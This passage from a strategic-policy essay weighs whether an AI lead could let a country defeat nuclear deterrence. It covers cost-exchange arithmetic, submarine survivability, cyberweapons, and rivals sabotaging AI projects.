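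His example uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 to cancel each dollar and loses the contest. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would spend only 10 cents.

But a fall in the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, ten times larger than the one Pimpale forecasts. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so neither side would have an advantage. In the longer version of his argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he writes of cuts by "orders of magnitude", so he may have the larger figure in mind.

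The example also holds the rival's costs constant. If AI makes the leader's interceptors *k* times cheaper and the rival's missiles *r* times cheaper, the leader spends

10 × *r*/*k*

dollars for each dollar the rival spends. The leader comes out ahead only if *k* is more than ten times *r*.

| Leader's costs fall by | Rival's costs fall by | Interceptor | Missile | Leader spends per rival dollar |
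|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| 10 times | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 10 times | 2 times | $1 million | $500,000 | $2 |
| 10 times | 10 times | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |
| 100 times | Nothing | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| 100 times | 10 times | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |

With a tenfold cut, any saving by the rival gives it back the advantage. China or the United States would probably make some saving, because the longer version assumes that both have already built AI into their defence industries. But Pimpale expects Russia to rely on open models several years behind the best, so its costs might fall much later. A much richer leader could afford to keep spending more than its rival, which makes parity more useful against a small country than against a large one.

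Pimpale's own evidence suggests that a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to reach and a hundredfold one very hard. In the accounts he examines from two rocket launch companies, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and producing and launching the rockets the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made research, development and administration free, the total would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, production and launch costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 percent. A hundredfold cut would require them to fall by about 97 or 98 percent, leaving almost nothing for materials, test equipment and the people who weld and assemble the parts.

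He can reasonably reply that the prices of purchased parts also include a good deal of office work. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, while its materials may cost a few thousand. Suppliers charge so much because they have to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales. But a leader that built interceptors by the thousand would already spread those costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

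Time may help the leader more than money does. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could build what it needs in two to five years, and could respond to the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could devise them. The systems that protect nuclear weapons take much longer to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. If science speeds up greatly, a rival could find a way to defeat such a submarine long before its owner could build another type.

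A country can protect an old submarine without replacing it, though. Pimpale accepts that a rival could build tunnels and decoys against satellite surveillance fairly quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than taking it away. At sea, the Soviet Union responded by putting a longer-range missile on a submarine that was still noisy.

### Opponents who adapt

Weisiger doubts that even a perfect intelligence would win easily. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even the best possible plan often fails. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 succeeded because of a deception, but the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. A smarter commander might choose better gambles but could still lose. Weisiger also expects early military AI to have blind spots, as today's models do, and enemies to look for them.

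He adds that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners, because they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same conclusion in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He lists a defender's options, including using decoys, moving weapons at random, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks and delivering the weapons by some other route. He thinks these would defeat even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage.

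The argument depends on the defender having these options in place before the attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States with a fully developed long-range missile force in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before their rival could spread its weapons across submarines and other launchers. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its forces in time. The large nuclear powers now have that protection, so a new weapon would have to defeat several kinds of launcher at once.

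The subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be enough against most countries, which have no nuclear weapons. Weisiger concedes that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that do not would grow. He still expects political limits, since military weakness was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Which weapons would be hardest to counter?

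The formula for the window of advantage implies that a leader does best with a weapon the rival has never seen. If the first use settles the conflict, a countermeasure that arrives three weeks later is useless. Software also helps, because the leader can copy it instantly and needs no factory that a satellite could photograph. Aschenbrenner's superhuman hacking campaign would have all of these features.

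A cyberweapon that relies on a flaw in a rival's system stops working if the rival removes the flaw. The rival may do this by accident in a routine update, so a stored cyberweapon can become useless without its owner noticing. Weisiger points out that no AI has a reliable way into a system with no outside connection. *Against racing to AGI* notes that cyberattacks have rarely had a severe effect, even in wars involving countries that are very good at them. Those countries did not have superhuman hackers, so past wars are not conclusive evidence, but they suggest that a general collapse would be much harder to cause than a series of breakdowns.

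Green and Long describe a choice between hiding a capability and revealing it, which is especially stark for a disarming strike. Pimpale points out that a leader that hides its forces gains nothing from them unless it starts a nuclear war, and that one successful spy could ruin the plan. If the leader reveals them, the rival might give in without a fight, or it might find a countermeasure first.

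### Could a leader know that no countermeasure exists?

A leader would have to be very confident before it relied on such a weapon, particularly against a nuclear power. Suppose that success would be worth *G* to the leader and failure would cost it *L*. An attack makes sense only if the probability of success is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If losing several cities would be 99 times as bad as victory would be good, the leader needs to be more than 99 percent sure. (A government that expects its rival to attack anyway has less to lose by acting, and might accept worse odds.)

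It is hard to be highly confident that an attack will succeed when several things have to go right. If an attack needs five steps to work, and each independently has a 98 percent chance, the whole attack has a chance of about 90 percent. A backup that catches failures raises this figure, which is why Pimpale's scenario relies so heavily on interceptors.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that AI won't end nuclear deterrence in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would probably not win in any meaningful sense. The defender could also play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Lalwani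 asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. According to a summary of the interview, even an attack that was 95 percent effective would leave Russia or China able to do enormous damage. Both accept that a very fast leap in AI could change that conclusion.

The leader cannot settle the question with a trial because, as Rodriguez, the interviewer, puts it, nobody can test a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target. The radar war shows how much that matters, since both sides lacked facts about the enemy's equipment. British engineers did not know that their X-Gerät jammers used the wrong tone until they had a captured set, and Germany did not know that a BBC transmitter could defeat Y-Gerät.

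Better AI could reduce the leader's uncertainty about whether a rival can counter its weapon. The leader could have its own systems search for countermeasures for months, and if they found none, a rival with weaker AI would be less likely to find one. But the rival knows its own forces, can look for a countermeasure that works only for them, and needs to find only one. The leader would be in a better position with both a large AI lead and a spy ring as good as John Walker's.

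Uncertainty could also push governments towards war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

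### What might rivals do before the weapon is ready?

A rival that can stop an AI project does not need to counter the weapon it would produce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at a strategic monopoly. They think the threat of sabotage could deter the attempt, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly disrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it might openly attack power plants and cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Burying the data centres would protect them from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long.

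Katzke and Futerman think this danger follows from the argument for racing. If superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces, the rival has good reason to risk a limited war to prevent it. A leader could avoid that risk only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals did not understand what it was building or thought they could win the race themselves. The last would mean that the leader was not far ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise warns that a government that feared for its country's survival might think a risk of nuclear war worth taking.

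In another chapter of the collection from Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government might therefore attack to stop a disarming weapon that could never have worked. It might instead build more missiles, or prepare to launch them on the first warning, which raises the chance of a war by mistake.

History is less clear about whether governments would act in time. Stalin did not treat the American atomic bomb as urgent until after Hiroshima, despite his spies' reports. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. AI companies today are much more open about what they hope to build, which may make rivals quicker to respond, but it has also given rivals longer to get used to the idea.

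*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage is unlikely to stop AI for good. Methods and chips would keep improving, so a state might eventually be able to train a dangerous model without a huge data centre. Security around the most important projects would probably improve too. If it kept out hackers and spies, a rival could sabotage those projects only with missiles, the most dangerous form of the threat.

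Sabotage would also have to delay the leader considerably. In Gan's main scenario, the follower needs a full year to catch up even if the leader has stopped. An attack that closed a few data centres for several weeks would leave most of the lead in place, and the rival would have to attack again when the leader was expecting it.
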